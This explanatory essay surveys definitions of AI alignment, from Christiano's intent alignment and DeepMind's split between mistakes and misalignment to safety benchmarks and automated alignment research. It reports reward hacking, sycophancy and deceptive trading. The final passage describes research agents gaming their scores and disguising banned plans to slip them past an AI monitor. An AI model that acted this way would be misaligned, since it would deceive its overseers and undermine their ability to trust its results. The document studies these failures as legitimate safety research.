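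Several of the 2016 accidents fall outside intent alignment. A cleaning robot that washes the office dog with soap may be trying to help, using what it learned in a factory, and a robot that puts a wet mop in a socket may not have learned what sockets do. These cases illustrate distributional shift and unsafe exploration, which are largely problems of knowledge. The speech recogniser and the photo software fall outside because they are so limited that it makes little sense to ask whether they were trying to help anyone. Christiano notes that it becomes hard to talk about alignment when a system has very little capability, for example when it cannot recognise its operator or communicate with them.

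Reward hacking is mostly a failure in what the system tries to do, at least if the robot that covers up a mess partly understands what its owner wants. The broken vase could be either kind of failure. If the robot did not know that people value vases, it made the sort of error that Christiano allows his assistant. If it knew and drove through the vase for a slightly higher score, it was not trying to do what its owner wanted. Poor oversight can cause both kinds of failure. Training on hurried human judgements might teach a robot to seek approval by hiding dirt, or might leave it unsure which objects to throw away.

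Many researchers use "misalignment" more broadly, to include failures caused by ignorance or clumsiness. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, a study of 20,574 working sessions published in 2026, counts an agent as misaligned if it fails to infer what the developer meant. By this standard, the assistant with the apples is misaligned. The study also leaves out failures in work the agent started on its own initiative, although some of these might interest Christiano most. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) describes a robot that plans correctly to pick up a bag of chips but crushes the chips by gripping the bag too hard, and classes this as "action misalignment". In Christiano's terms, the robot was trying but lacked skill.

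Jha and colleagues call one common usage of "alignment" "task reliability". On this view, a system is misaligned to the extent that its outputs fall short of the most competent outputs possible, so aligning a system is the same as making it better at its task. They contrast this with two other ideals, one about AI's effects on society and the other about avoiding an AI takeover. A count of "misaligned" behaviour can therefore mean different things in different papers, and a high count may not reflect the system's motives at all.

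### What does it mean for a model to try?

Christiano calls his own definition "extremely imprecise" and says that nobody is sure how to apply words such as "intention", "incentive" and "motive" to an AI system. He thinks it is a mistake to assume that a system tries to maximise the objective it was trained on, and he compares training to evolution. Natural selection optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but it would be wrong to conclude that a person has an incentive to maximise it. Similarly, a robot trained on a delivery score may or may not pursue the score itself.

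This makes the definition harder to apply than the 2016 classification, for which an investigator can read the objective function and ask what a perfect learner would do with it. Christiano's definition also requires knowing what the system came to pursue, which isn't recorded in any score.

Christiano considers "what H wants" even more problematic than "trying". People's wishes conflict and change, and people are often wrong about what they want. He treats deciding what the phrase means, and expressing it in a form that can guide a system, as part of the alignment problem. He can still leave out errors about H's preferences, because developers have to decide what it means for H to want something, but an aligned system can be wrong about whether H wants apples.

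He replies to the charge of vagueness that the definition probably corresponds to some more precise concept, though this might not become clear until researchers have made significant progress. The difficulty has persisted, and *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which collects reports of AI systems deceiving people or working against them, finds the line between "bad at following instructions" and "pursuing different goals" inherently blurred.

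*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) takes the objection further, arguing that unless someone specifies the relevant intention before the outcome is known, people can call almost any harmful result unintended afterwards. Misalignment then becomes a label for failure in general, and nobody can test for it independently. This is a fair criticism of anyone who infers misalignment from harm. Christiano's definition avoids this, since his aligned assistant can cause plenty of harm, and a developer can write down in advance what a system should do. But written instructions are never complete. The designer of the delivery robot had not thought about vases, so an investigator would have to reconstruct what the designer would have wanted, and hindsight could bias that reconstruction.

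*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) tries to avoid judging motive by measuring how consistent a model's failures are. When a model attempts the same task many times, its errors may repeat in the same direction (bias) or scatter unpredictably (variance). According to the paper, failures that are mostly bias will look like misalignment, and failures that are mostly variance will resemble industrial accidents. Consistency is much easier to measure than intention, but it does not divide cases as Christiano does. An assistant with a fixed false belief about H's tastes would buy apples every time, making a perfectly consistent error while still trying to do what H wants.

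The distinction can be much less useful when a system's beliefs are far from the truth. A later critic of Christiano's post asked about a system that infers a person's goals from their behaviour. If its assumptions about human behaviour are badly wrong, it may infer entirely the wrong goals and pursue them skilfully. On the *de dicto* reading, it is still trying to do what the person wants, but the person may be no better off than with a system that never tried to.

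Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who defended the definition, agreed that catastrophic but well-intentioned mistakes were possible in theory, though he thought they would be surprising. He argued that it would be hard to call a system aligned if it could predict that its user would forbid an irreversible action and took the action anyway. The critic answered that the system might not be able to predict this, or that something might have manipulated the user into agreeing. Shah's argument works best for systems that model their users well, so it depends on some degree of competence.

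### Motivation and competence, definition and optimisation

In a comment on the original post, Shah had already made what some readers considered the clearest case for the definition. He contrasted two ways to divide the task of building systems that do what people want. In the first, which he called definition and optimisation, researchers define the behaviour they want and then find a way to obtain it. In the second, motivation and competence, they build a system that is trying to do what people want and then make it competent enough to succeed.

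The 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues is closer to the split between definition and optimisation, since it separates wrong objectives from failures to learn or act on a correct one. Shah saw several advantages in the alternative, which separates motivation from competence. If a powerful optimiser works from a slightly wrong definition, Goodhart's law suggests that the results may be very bad. A slightly incompetent helper would probably cause only small problems, and he hoped that a slightly wrong motivation might also do limited damage. He also noted that people have never managed to write down exactly what they want, but often succeed in helping one another. A helper can also ask questions and accept correction while it works, which has no natural place in the definition and optimisation approach.

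Shah acknowledged that motivation and competence are informal notions. Researchers already had a mathematical theory of systems that maximise a given quantity, but little work existed on the alternative. He also noted that many researchers would expect any sufficiently intelligent system to behave as if it maximised something, which would bring back the old difficulties, but he did not find that argument compelling.

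His point about small errors is plausible for an assistant that works under supervision. It is weaker for a system that acts quickly and on a large scale, because a small misunderstanding can affect many people before anyone corrects it.

### Good intentions and good outcomes

People ultimately care about what happens to them, whatever the system was trying to do. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that helped to introduce the term "AI alignment", therefore distinguishes intent alignment, where a system's intentions match what is good, from "outcome alignment", where its effects do. He considers intent alignment the cleaner category and thinks it includes the most important current problems. But he also wants a word for outcomes, so that researchers keep their goal in view. By his account, MIRI chose "alignment" as a neutral replacement for "Friendly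 AI", but failed to agree on a common meaning with others who adopted the term.

Bensinger granted that outcome alignment does not separate work on alignment from work on capability, because a more capable system usually produces better outcomes when it is trying to help. To restore the separation, he suggested counting research more as capability work if it brings harder results within reach, and more as alignment work if it makes results more desirable at a given level of difficulty. Another participant in that discussion objected that a system might want to kill everyone and still count as aligned because its developers had made sure it could not get away with it. As with the assistant who meant to buy apples and brought home oranges, the system's aim differs from the result.

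In the discussion of Christiano's post, Wei Dai found the division into motivation and competence useful, but did not accept that all the urgent problems concerned motivation. An AI system that sincerely wanted to help might still damage people's values, for example by giving them power faster than their moral judgement could adapt, or by producing a wrong but extremely persuasive philosophical argument. Other AI systems might also try to manipulate people, and good intentions alone would not protect anyone from that.

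Shah replied that a well-motivated system would probably realise that it should help people understand their values and, until they do, avoid irreversible actions with large effects. Dai answered that a system cannot tell which actions have large effects unless it already knows what people value. Shah was less optimistic about manipulation, although he thought the problem was further off. He thought that protecting people against it probably requires a very competent system, and that they cannot wait for the system to improve while others are trying to manipulate them. The argument for treating competence as less urgent is weakest in this case.

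### DeepMind's mistakes and misalignment

In April 2025, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind drew the same distinction in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They consider only harms from AGI that are severe enough to damage humanity significantly, and they group the risks by the kind of remedy each needs.

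Misuse occurs when a user deliberately causes harm with an AI system, against the developer's intent. Misalignment occurs when the system itself knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. A mistake occurs when the system causes harm the developer did not intend, without knowing that its outputs would cause it. Shah and colleagues also list structural risks, which arise from interactions among many people, organisations and systems. They say the areas overlap and do not cover every case.

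An AI agent that runs a power grid makes a mistake if it sends too much current through a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. The line burns out and causes a power cut. If the agent had known about the line's condition and overloaded it anyway, against its developer's intent, the same power cut would have been a case of misalignment.

Under this division, much of what Amodei and colleagues called accidents counts as misalignment. Shah and colleagues name two sources of misalignment: specification gaming (their term for reward hacking and related faults in the objective or the training data) and goal misgeneralisation. *The AI Risk Spectrum* also has a category for misalignment, but it treats accidents as a "risk amplifier" that makes other risks more likely and more severe.

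### What "knowingly" covers

As Shah and colleagues use the term, a system can act knowingly without having formed a plan to do harm. They count an output as misaligned if it causes harm for intrinsic reasons that the designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the AI system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the system or in its training process. The system does not have to be able to put the reason into words, as long as researchers could train a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity, to detect it.

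An extrinsic reason lies in the surroundings. Suppose an AI system makes a joke about death that would normally be funny, but the user is at a funeral and nobody has told the system. The joke is a mistake because the harm depends on a fact the system did not have.

Under this definition, misalignment includes behaviour that few people would call scheming. One of the paper's examples is a system that rejects loan applications from a minority group too often because part of the model responds to the applicant's protected status. Another is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. Shah and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model's assessment of an argument matched the user's stated opinion 80% of the time. Human raters may have rewarded answers that agreed with them, in which case the training process was at fault and the reason for the behaviour was intrinsic.

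Training might lead a system to sincerely believe that a harmful action is right. Shah and colleagues imagine a trading system that developers reward for making money and punish only when they catch it trading on inside information. The system might come to believe that its trades are legitimate, perhaps by forgetting about the fraud. Shah and colleagues class this as misalignment. It is less clear whether it counts as misalignment under Christiano's definition, because a system with that belief might still be trying to do what its operator wants.

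The two definitions can also classify the apple purchase differently. If the assistant had no access to information about H's taste, buying apples was a mistake in DeepMind's sense, and Christiano would call the assistant aligned. But if training had repeatedly rewarded the assistant for assuming that everyone likes apples, the error would come from the training process, and DeepMind's definition would arguably make it misalignment. Christiano could still call the assistant aligned, because its intentions towards H could be just as good as in the first case.

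The boundary is also not always clear in real examples. Shah and colleagues cite an AI system that failed to recognise sarcasm and seriously suggested using glue to keep cheese on a pizza, which they call a mistake. But the sarcasm was presumably detectable in the text, and a probe might show that the model had registered the suggestion as a joke, in which case the reason for the bad advice would be intrinsic. The advice alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

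The definition is broad for a practical reason. Shah and colleagues argue that one can assess misalignment on a given input by examining the model, but that assessing mistakes also requires knowledge of the environment in which it operates. If overseers had all the information the system had when it produced an output, and always judged correctly whether to approve it, they could rule out misalignment. Shah and colleagues call this principle informed oversight, and say they do not know whether it will be effective. It would not catch a mistake such as a new chemical compound with destructive properties that neither the system nor the overseers had predicted. Such mistakes would need other remedies.

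### Is ordinary safety engineering enough for mistakes?

Shah and colleagues leave mistakes out of the rest of their paper because they think mistakes are much less likely than misuse or misalignment to cause severe harm. A system that makes a mistake is not an adversary looking for gaps in the precautions around it, so standard practices such as testing should work about as well for AI mistakes as for human ones. They argue that severe harm from human mistakes is already extremely unlikely, partly because of these practices and partly because severe harm is a very high bar. They also expect existing defences against attackers to stop someone who makes an innocent mistake.

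The paper names better capabilities as a major remedy for mistakes, since mistakes come from a lack of capability or information. AI companies already work hard on capability, which gives safety researchers another reason to concentrate on something else. When more assurance is needed, the paper recommends keeping AI out of situations where a few actions could cause severe harm, such as decisions to use nuclear weapons. It also recommends "shields", which check that an action is safe before the system carries it out. Developers have used one for an AI system that cools data centres. Finally, it recommends deploying AI gradually in settings with increasingly high stakes, as developers have done with self-driving cars.

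Giving a system more information is a somewhat different remedy from making it more capable. Medical staff often pass on important facts by word of mouth, so Shah and colleagues point out that an AI system with access only to digital records may make a poor decision. A more capable system might notice that something was missing and ask, as Christiano's assistant would. But it could not ask about everything, and a hospital might prevent more errors by writing the facts down than by buying a better model.

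The argument about severe harm is reasonable. A single wrong action by a grid controller can cut off a city, but it is hard to see how it could seriously damage humanity. However, the argument doesn't settle how much harm mistakes do below that level, where most accidents of the 2016 kind belong. Power cuts and wrong medical decisions matter to the people they affect, even if they fall outside the paper's scope.

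The comparison with human mistakes is weaker, because different people often make different mistakes. Suppose ten power companies each employ a controller who has a 1% chance of making a particular error in a given situation. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten controllers make the error is 0.01¹⁰, or one in 10²⁰. If the companies instead use ten copies of one model, and all the copies respond to the situation in the same way, the chance may be as high as 1%. Human errors are not fully independent either, since controllers share manuals and training. Still, precautions that rely on one operator noticing another's error may work less well when both are copies of the same model.

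Safety engineering also takes time, and engineers have learned much of it from earlier failures. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that AI will speed up its own development so much that people have "very little calendar time" to notice problems and react. This would make gradual deployment harder, because it depends on finding and repairing faults while the stakes are low. Their claim about mistakes also assumes that people will continue to apply known precautions to AI systems. Casper and Mindermann found that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, which supports the view that the methods work but also suggests that developers and users do not always apply them.

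Some of the paper's measures against misalignment would also help with mistakes. Shah and colleagues propose that developers treat an AI system as an untrusted insider, restrict its access and monitor what it does. Preventing the grid controller from raising the current above a safe limit protects against both ignorance and malice. But somebody still has to know the safe limit, and a monitor that lacks information about the damaged line will approve the same fatal instruction.

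Shah and colleagues recognise two settings in which mistakes could plausibly cause severe harm. In military applications, competition may lead states to deploy AI despite the risks. In scientific research, an AI system might develop a dangerous technology without recognising the danger. Their example is "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary living things. If scientists had not already warned about it, an AI system might have developed it without understanding the risks. Testing is a poor safeguard in cases where the first successful test can itself cause the disaster.

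The assistant in Christiano's post who builds an unaligned AI system by mistake may belong with these exceptions. Shah used the same example in 2018 to show how a well-motivated system could still contribute to human extinction. In the 2025 paper, he and his colleagues expect that AI may take on more of the work of making AI safe, which would give a well-meaning but mistaken system an opportunity to make this error. The system it builds could then be an adversary, even though no person or AI intended that.

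## The objection that safety and capability cannot be separated

Shah and colleagues largely left mistakes for ordinary progress to fix, because AI companies already work hard on capability. Some people apply similar reasoning to safety as a whole and doubt that it is a separate task from improving capability. They may mean that companies have to align their systems to sell them, that safety tests mostly measure capability, or that safety research also makes systems more capable. These claims are independent, and the evidence for each is different.

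### Alignment as product quality

Jensen Huang, who heads the chip maker Nvidia, made the commercial argument on the podcast No Priors around the start of 2026. Zuhair, in *NVIDIA's CEO Says You Shouldn't Talk Bad About AI*, quotes him as saying that the first part of a product's safety is that it "performed as advertised". Huang compared AI to a car, whose safety depends first on whether it works, not on whether somebody might use it as a missile. He said that people had talked two years earlier about slowing the industry down, but developers had carried on and AI had "become able to do what we ask it to do". Christiano and Brockman had explained accident prevention in almost the same words in 2016, but Huang credits the result to ordinary progress.

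A company whose assistant ignores instructions will lose customers to one whose assistant follows them. Its users will also find far more faults than a research group could, and will report them for free. Casper and Mindermann found that doubts about reliability hold back the adoption of agents, which suggests that companies do face commercial pressure to make their systems reliable.

Slashdot's *CEO Jensen Huang Says AI Doomerism Has 'Done a Lot of Damage'* relays a Business Insider report in which Huang called it "too simplistic" to dismiss either the pessimists or the optimists entirely. He did not say that performance was all there is to safety. The stronger claim is that the market will supply alignment, but customers put pressure on a company only over faults they notice and mind. They may enjoy a flattering answer more than a true one, and they may never hear about harm to other people,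 such as those whom Google's photo software labelled. The assistant that buys apples for a commission and hides this from its owner would keep its customers until they found out.

A more philosophical version of the argument holds that intelligence itself brings good aims. Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, rejected the simplest form of this view in a conversation with the computer scientist Stuart Russell (Future of Life Institute, *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations*, 2020). He said that what you want and how to get it are "two logically independent questions", so a system's intelligence does not by definition give it any particular goal. But he also thought that reasoning could lead an agent some way towards morality. An agent whose interests depend on how others treat it has to persuade them to treat it well, and it cannot easily do that by arguing that only its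 own interests count. This might apply to an AI system that needed people's cooperation, but the argument is much less reassuring about a system that could do without it.

### The InstructGPT comparison

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), an OpenAI paper that Christiano co-wrote, compared the effect of making a language model bigger with the effect of training it on what people want. The experiment started from GPT-3, a model trained to predict the next piece of text on web pages, which is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

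Ouyang and colleagues added three stages of training. They hired 40 contractors, who wrote examples of good answers for the model to imitate. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and a second model, called a reward model, learned to predict their rankings. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train the language model to give answers that the reward model scored highly. They called the resulting models InstructGPT. Each stage used between 13,000 and 33,000 requests, most of them from OpenAI's customers.

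The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion weights, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. On tasks that required answers to use only information from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%. InstructGPT also produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, but it did not do significantly better on two tests of bias.

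The models are old, but the comparison is still evidence against the idea that capability brings alignment with it, because a model more than a hundred times larger was worse at giving people what they had asked for. The comparison is weaker evidence against Huang's argument, because a company did this work on its own product, using its own customers' requests. The market may well supply this kind of alignment, but achieving it still required research.

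The experiment also shows that it is hard to tell a model's motive from its skill by asking people which answer they prefer. A contractor picks the better answer, whether it is better because the model followed the request more closely or because it had more knowledge. Ouyang and colleagues add that they aligned the model with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves, rather than with any broader notion of human values.

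OpenAI later rejected the separation that it had announced in 2016. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, written after the release of ChatGPT, calls it a "false dichotomy" to talk about safety and capabilities separately, on the grounds that the two are "correlated in many ways" and that the company's best safety work had come from its most capable models. The next sentence, however, says that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress must increase, and nobody could tell whether it was increasing without measuring the two separately. Correlated things are still distinct, and one can change without the other, as when a diet changes a person's weight but not their height.

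### How "Safetywashing" compared benchmarks

Whether researchers can measure safety separately from capability is an empirical question. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how far scores on safety benchmarks (standard tests developers use to compare models) just repeat what capability benchmarks show. The title refers to presenting gains in capability as progress on safety.

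They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning. They put the scores in a matrix B, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescaled each column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

They then reduced each row to a single number with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of columns along which the models differ most. If PC₁ is the list of weights, then

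capabilities score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ.

This one number accounted for 70.8% of the variation among the chat models, so a model that did well on one capability benchmark usually did well on the others.

Finally, Ren and colleagues ran the same models on each safety benchmark, scored so that higher meant safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation between safety and capability. The correlation is 100% if both scores rank the models in the same order, 0% if the rankings are unrelated and −100% if one ranking is the reverse of the other. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and Ren and colleagues treat anything below 40% as low.

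| Safety benchmark | What a safe model does | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long passages correctly | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives the kind of answers people prefer in conversation | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
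| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids stereotypes common in the United States | 28.5% |
| Human jailbreaks | Refuses harmful requests disguised by people | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harm and power-seeking in text adventures | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Does not simply repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks largely measure capability. They also correlated safety scores with the amount of computation used to train each model and got similar figures, including 83.1% for TruthfulQA. A developer could therefore improve many safety scores simply by training a larger model.

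The negative figures matter just as much. More capable models were better at recognising moral considerations but also more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. This resembles Christiano's distinction between what an assistant knows and what it is trying to do. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of ethical knowledge may track capability more closely than tests of behaviour, but warn against relying on this rule without measuring each benchmark. The weapons result is less surprising, since some knowledge counts as unsafe on that test and more capable models know more.

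Even the choice of formula can turn a safety measure into a capability measure. Calibration means that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, and one common measure of it is the Brier score, where lower is better. Let c be the model's confidence in an answer and p the share of answers given with that confidence that are correct. Then

Brier score = E[(p − c)²] + E[p(1 − p)],

where E stands for the average over answers. The first term is the calibration error, but the second shrinks as a model becomes very accurate, however honest it is about its uncertainty. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence, while another is right 90% of the time and always states 80%. The first is perfectly calibrated, with a score of 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. The second is too modest, but scores 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10, which looks better. Among the language models that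 Ren and colleagues tested, good Brier scores had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy. For a measure based on the calibration error alone, the figure was 20.1%.

Ren and colleagues want to define AI safety research as a set of goals that researchers can separate from general capability by measurement, and they ask the designers of new safety benchmarks to report the correlation with capability. If a safety property improves with scale anyway, they think safety researchers should move on to problems that persist or get worse. Their conclusion is nearly the opposite of the claim that safety is just capability under another name, though people could cite the same results as proof of that claim.

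They are harsher about scalable oversight and about alignment research, much of which they regard as capability work with a different label. Scores on two question sets used in oversight experiments, QuALITY and GPQA, had correlations of 88.8% and 77.7% with general capability, so a higher score on either is no evidence of better oversight. But many of these experiments use the questions to measure how much a method such as debate helps a weak judge reach the right answer, and comparing the raw scores of different models cannot show that.

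### What a high correlation does and does not prove

Five invented models show how much a high correlation leaves open.

| Model | Capabilities score | Hours of safety training | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4 | 10 | 52% |
| B | −1 | 20 | 55% |
| C | 1 | 40 | 60% |
| D | 2 | 30 | 58% |
| E | 5 | 50 | 66% |

The rankings by capability and by safe answers differ only in the order of C and D. With n models, the Spearman correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Here it is 1 − 12/120, or 90%, which is higher than any figure in the previous table.

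A buyer who saw only the last column could not tell whether E was safer than A because of safety research or because it was a stronger model. If E's developer advertised the 14-point difference as progress on safety, it would be making the claim that Ren and colleagues object to.

But the correlation does not prove that capability made the models safer. The share of safe answers exactly follows the hours of safety training, so the correlation with capability could exist solely because developers of stronger models also gave them more hours of safety training. The correlation also does not show that safety can improve only with capability, since C is safer than the more capable D. And it does not measure how safe the best model is. E still answers unsafely 34% of the time.

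Safety training is unlikely to explain all of the real results. Ren and colleagues also tested 27 base models, which had not had the later training that turns a model into a chat assistant, and TruthfulQA scores still had a 69.7% correlation with capability. For that benchmark at least, differences in general capability probably explain much of the difference in scores.

### Safety research that raises capability

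Even if a benchmark measures safety well, the research behind it may still make models more capable. Hendrycks and Mazeika, who both contributed to "Safetywashing", had written about this problem earlier in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022). They start from the view that intelligence can help or harm safety. A more intelligent model can avoid failures more easily, but it can also do more damage or be more useful to a malicious person. They compare this to the difference between intellectual and moral virtues, since a quick-witted and rigorous person is not necessarily honest or kind.

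They then imagine a researcher who wants to improve model A on some measure of safety. Model B is safer than A and equally capable, while model C is both safer and more capable. They call C's added capability a capabilities externality. Because capability can harm safety, C's overall effect on risk is less clear than B's. They therefore ask researchers to improve the balance between safety and capabilities, and recommend that cautious researchers avoid raising general capabilities at all.

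They give examples of capability improvements that also improve safety, and of safety work that also improves capability. Pretraining makes models more accurate and more robust. A better model of the world makes an agent more capable and less likely to cause side effects by accident. A system that plans further ahead can accomplish harder tasks and may also be more careful about irreversible actions. As for safety work, training a model on people's preferences over tasks such as summarising and programming tends to make it more intelligent, because users prefer smarter models. Work on truthfulness also improves capability when it mainly increases accuracy, so they advise safety researchers to concentrate on calibration and honesty.

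InstructGPT shows how much the balance between safety and capability depends on how capability is measured. Ouyang and colleagues found that their training lowered GPT-3's scores on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. They called this an "alignment tax" and greatly reduced it by mixing some of the original training back in. By those tests, they had made the model safer and slightly less capable, which is an excellent result for the balance. But they also argued that public tests did not reflect how customers used the models, and InstructGPT did much better on customers' requests. If capability is measured by usefulness, the same training raised it considerably.

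Another difficulty with the idea of a ratio is that safety and capability have no common unit. Hendrycks and Mazeika get around this in practice by asking whether a method makes a model safer than it would have been by default. Their example is anomaly detection, which means recognising inputs unlike those a system learned from. More accurate image classifiers are usually better at this too, but some methods improve detection well beyond what a classifier's accuracy would predict. Researchers can therefore make separate progress on safety even where it normally rises with capability.

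Some researchers say they need more capable systems to study certain long-term dangers. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many other safety problems are still neglected, and that safety researchers can wait for somebody else to build the systems. That is good advice for a university group, but it applies less well to OpenAI, which traced its best safety work to its most capable models and was building those models itself. Others argue that a well-intentioned company should race ahead of its competitors. Hendrycks and Mazeika doubt that it could keep a large lead, or that racing would reduce risk more than spending the same resources on safety.

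If safety researchers avoided all capabilities externalities, they would have to give up some work that obviously prevents accidents. A speech recogniser that understands more accents is more capable and also safer on an emergency line. Whether a safety researcher should work on that improvement depends largely on whether a company would make it anyway. Hendrycks and Mazeika would probably accept this, since they rank problems partly by how neglected they are and warn against a "safety vs. capabilities" framing. Their rule helps researchers choose among projects, but it does not determine which failures are accidents.

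### Evidence that failures are absent

Research that improves both safety and capability may still need different evidence for each. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) argues that mainstream AI research shows what a system can do, while alignment research has to show what it cannot be made to do. Successes can establish a capability, but a safety claim has to rule out failures, including those that hostile users or unfamiliar conditions might provoke. On this view, if a system scores 99.9% on a benchmark, the 0.1% of cases it got wrong are more informative than the score.

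The difference is large even in a simple calculation. One correct proof is enough to show that a model can prove a theorem. But if a model passes n independent tests without a harmful failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% level of confidence. After 3,000 perfect tests, the rate could still be 0.1%, which would mean 1,000 failures a day in a service that handles a million requests. Hendrycks and Mazeika measure reliability in "nines", defined as

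k = −log₁₀(1 − p),

where p is the probability of success, so 99.9% is three nines and 99.99% is four. Each additional nine requires about ten times as many perfect tests. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves in the tests as it does in real use.

Navaie adds that mainstream research usually reports average performance, while alignment research has to limit how bad the worst outcomes can be. In aviation, engineers aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Navaie does not propose this number for AI, which lacks comparable accident statistics, but does want safety claims to meet a stricter standard of evidence as the possible harm becomes more severe and harder to reverse.

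Some results in "Safetywashing" are consistent with this. For image classifiers, scores on a fixed set of naturally difficult pictures had a correlation of 97.9% with general accuracy. When an attacker instead searched for small changes to a picture that would fool the particular model, the correlation was −41.8%. Language models showed a similar contrast between older sets of difficult text and jailbreaks. Safety scores may look like capability scores partly because many safety scores are averages over fixed questions.

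This is a good reply to Huang, because a product can work as advertised for almost everyone and still fail disastrously in rare cases. But it doesn't separate safety from capability as neatly as Navaie suggests. The maker of a self-driving car needs evidence about rare failures before it can claim that the car drives well, and a pharmaceutical company cannot sell a drug on its benefits alone. The standard of evidence seems to depend on how much harm a failure would do, regardless of whether the cause is a wrong aim or a lack of skill.

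Safety researchers may not meet this standard themselves. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found that four reported worst-case or adversarial results and nine discussed their limitations, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Navaie coded the papers alone, and because the sample is so small, the true share of papers citing such checks could be as high as 27.8%. A study of at least 30 papers is under way. Navaie also concedes that no finite set of tests could fully assure the safety of a general-purpose system, because its possible inputs are practically unlimited.

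### Using capable models for safety research

If more capable models can do research, developers can use some of that capability to work on safety. Fortune (2026) reported in September that some people hope AI systems that design their own successors will also find new ways to keep them aligned with human intentions. Many safety experts doubt that alignment would keep pace.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested a limited version of this hope at Anthropic and the University of California, Berkeley. They asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of failure in small open models:

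- sycophancy
- compliance with jailbreaks
- prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes
- power-seeking
- deception
- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking
- concealing uncertainty

Four agents surveyed the literature on one failure, and five others then worked on it in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and submitted its code to an AI monitor for approval. It then trained the target model for about half an hour on a single processor. A separate program tested the model on three to five benchmarks and calculated, for each one,

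fraction of the gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

A model that improved from 60% to 80% closed half of the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the fractions closed across the benchmarks, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. They could not train on the benchmark questions or copy answers from a stronger model.

Methods also failed the evaluation if they clearly lowered the model's scores on general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. Ouyang and colleagues had treated following instructions as the aim of alignment. Four years later, Chen and colleagues counted it among the capabilities that alignment training must not damage, so the line between alignment and capability had moved as the technology improved. Because the evaluation tested only for losses, a method that made a model both safer and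 more capable would have passed, although half an hour of training is unlikely to add much general capability.

For all ten failures, the highest-ranked method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Improvements also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, and appeared in nearly all open-ended conversations in which another AI system tried to provoke bad behaviour. Agents that worked on only one benchmark did not find methods that generalised. These results are some evidence against the strongest form of the objection, because researchers reduced specific failures while largely preserving the capabilities they measured. The failures did not disappear, however, and in the comparisons that tested parts of the set-up, the complete system closed between 23% and 29% of the gap on sycophancy.

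Chen and colleagues also compared the agents with 28 human researchers, who had an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and they took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. Starting the agents from human ideas did not improve their results.

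The contest favoured the agents, which could learn from one attempt before making the next, while the humans submitted an idea once and never saw how it performed. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so some of their lead may be luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and do not regard the figures as a direct comparison. They also note that researchers at leading companies might have had stronger ideas, with more time and resources. They see the result as support for a division of labour in which humans choose the tests, agents search for promising methods, and humans refine them.

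In a further experiment, a slightly weaker model helped align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65% on an alignment audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released version. However, the early version had already received some training relevant to alignment, and the audit covered only ten known failures, not alignment in general.

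More capable research agents can also misbehave. The monitors identified cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance, but some agents disguised a banned plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the cheating attempts became a reported result. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying hard to escape detection, and that a more determined one might tamper with the scoring.

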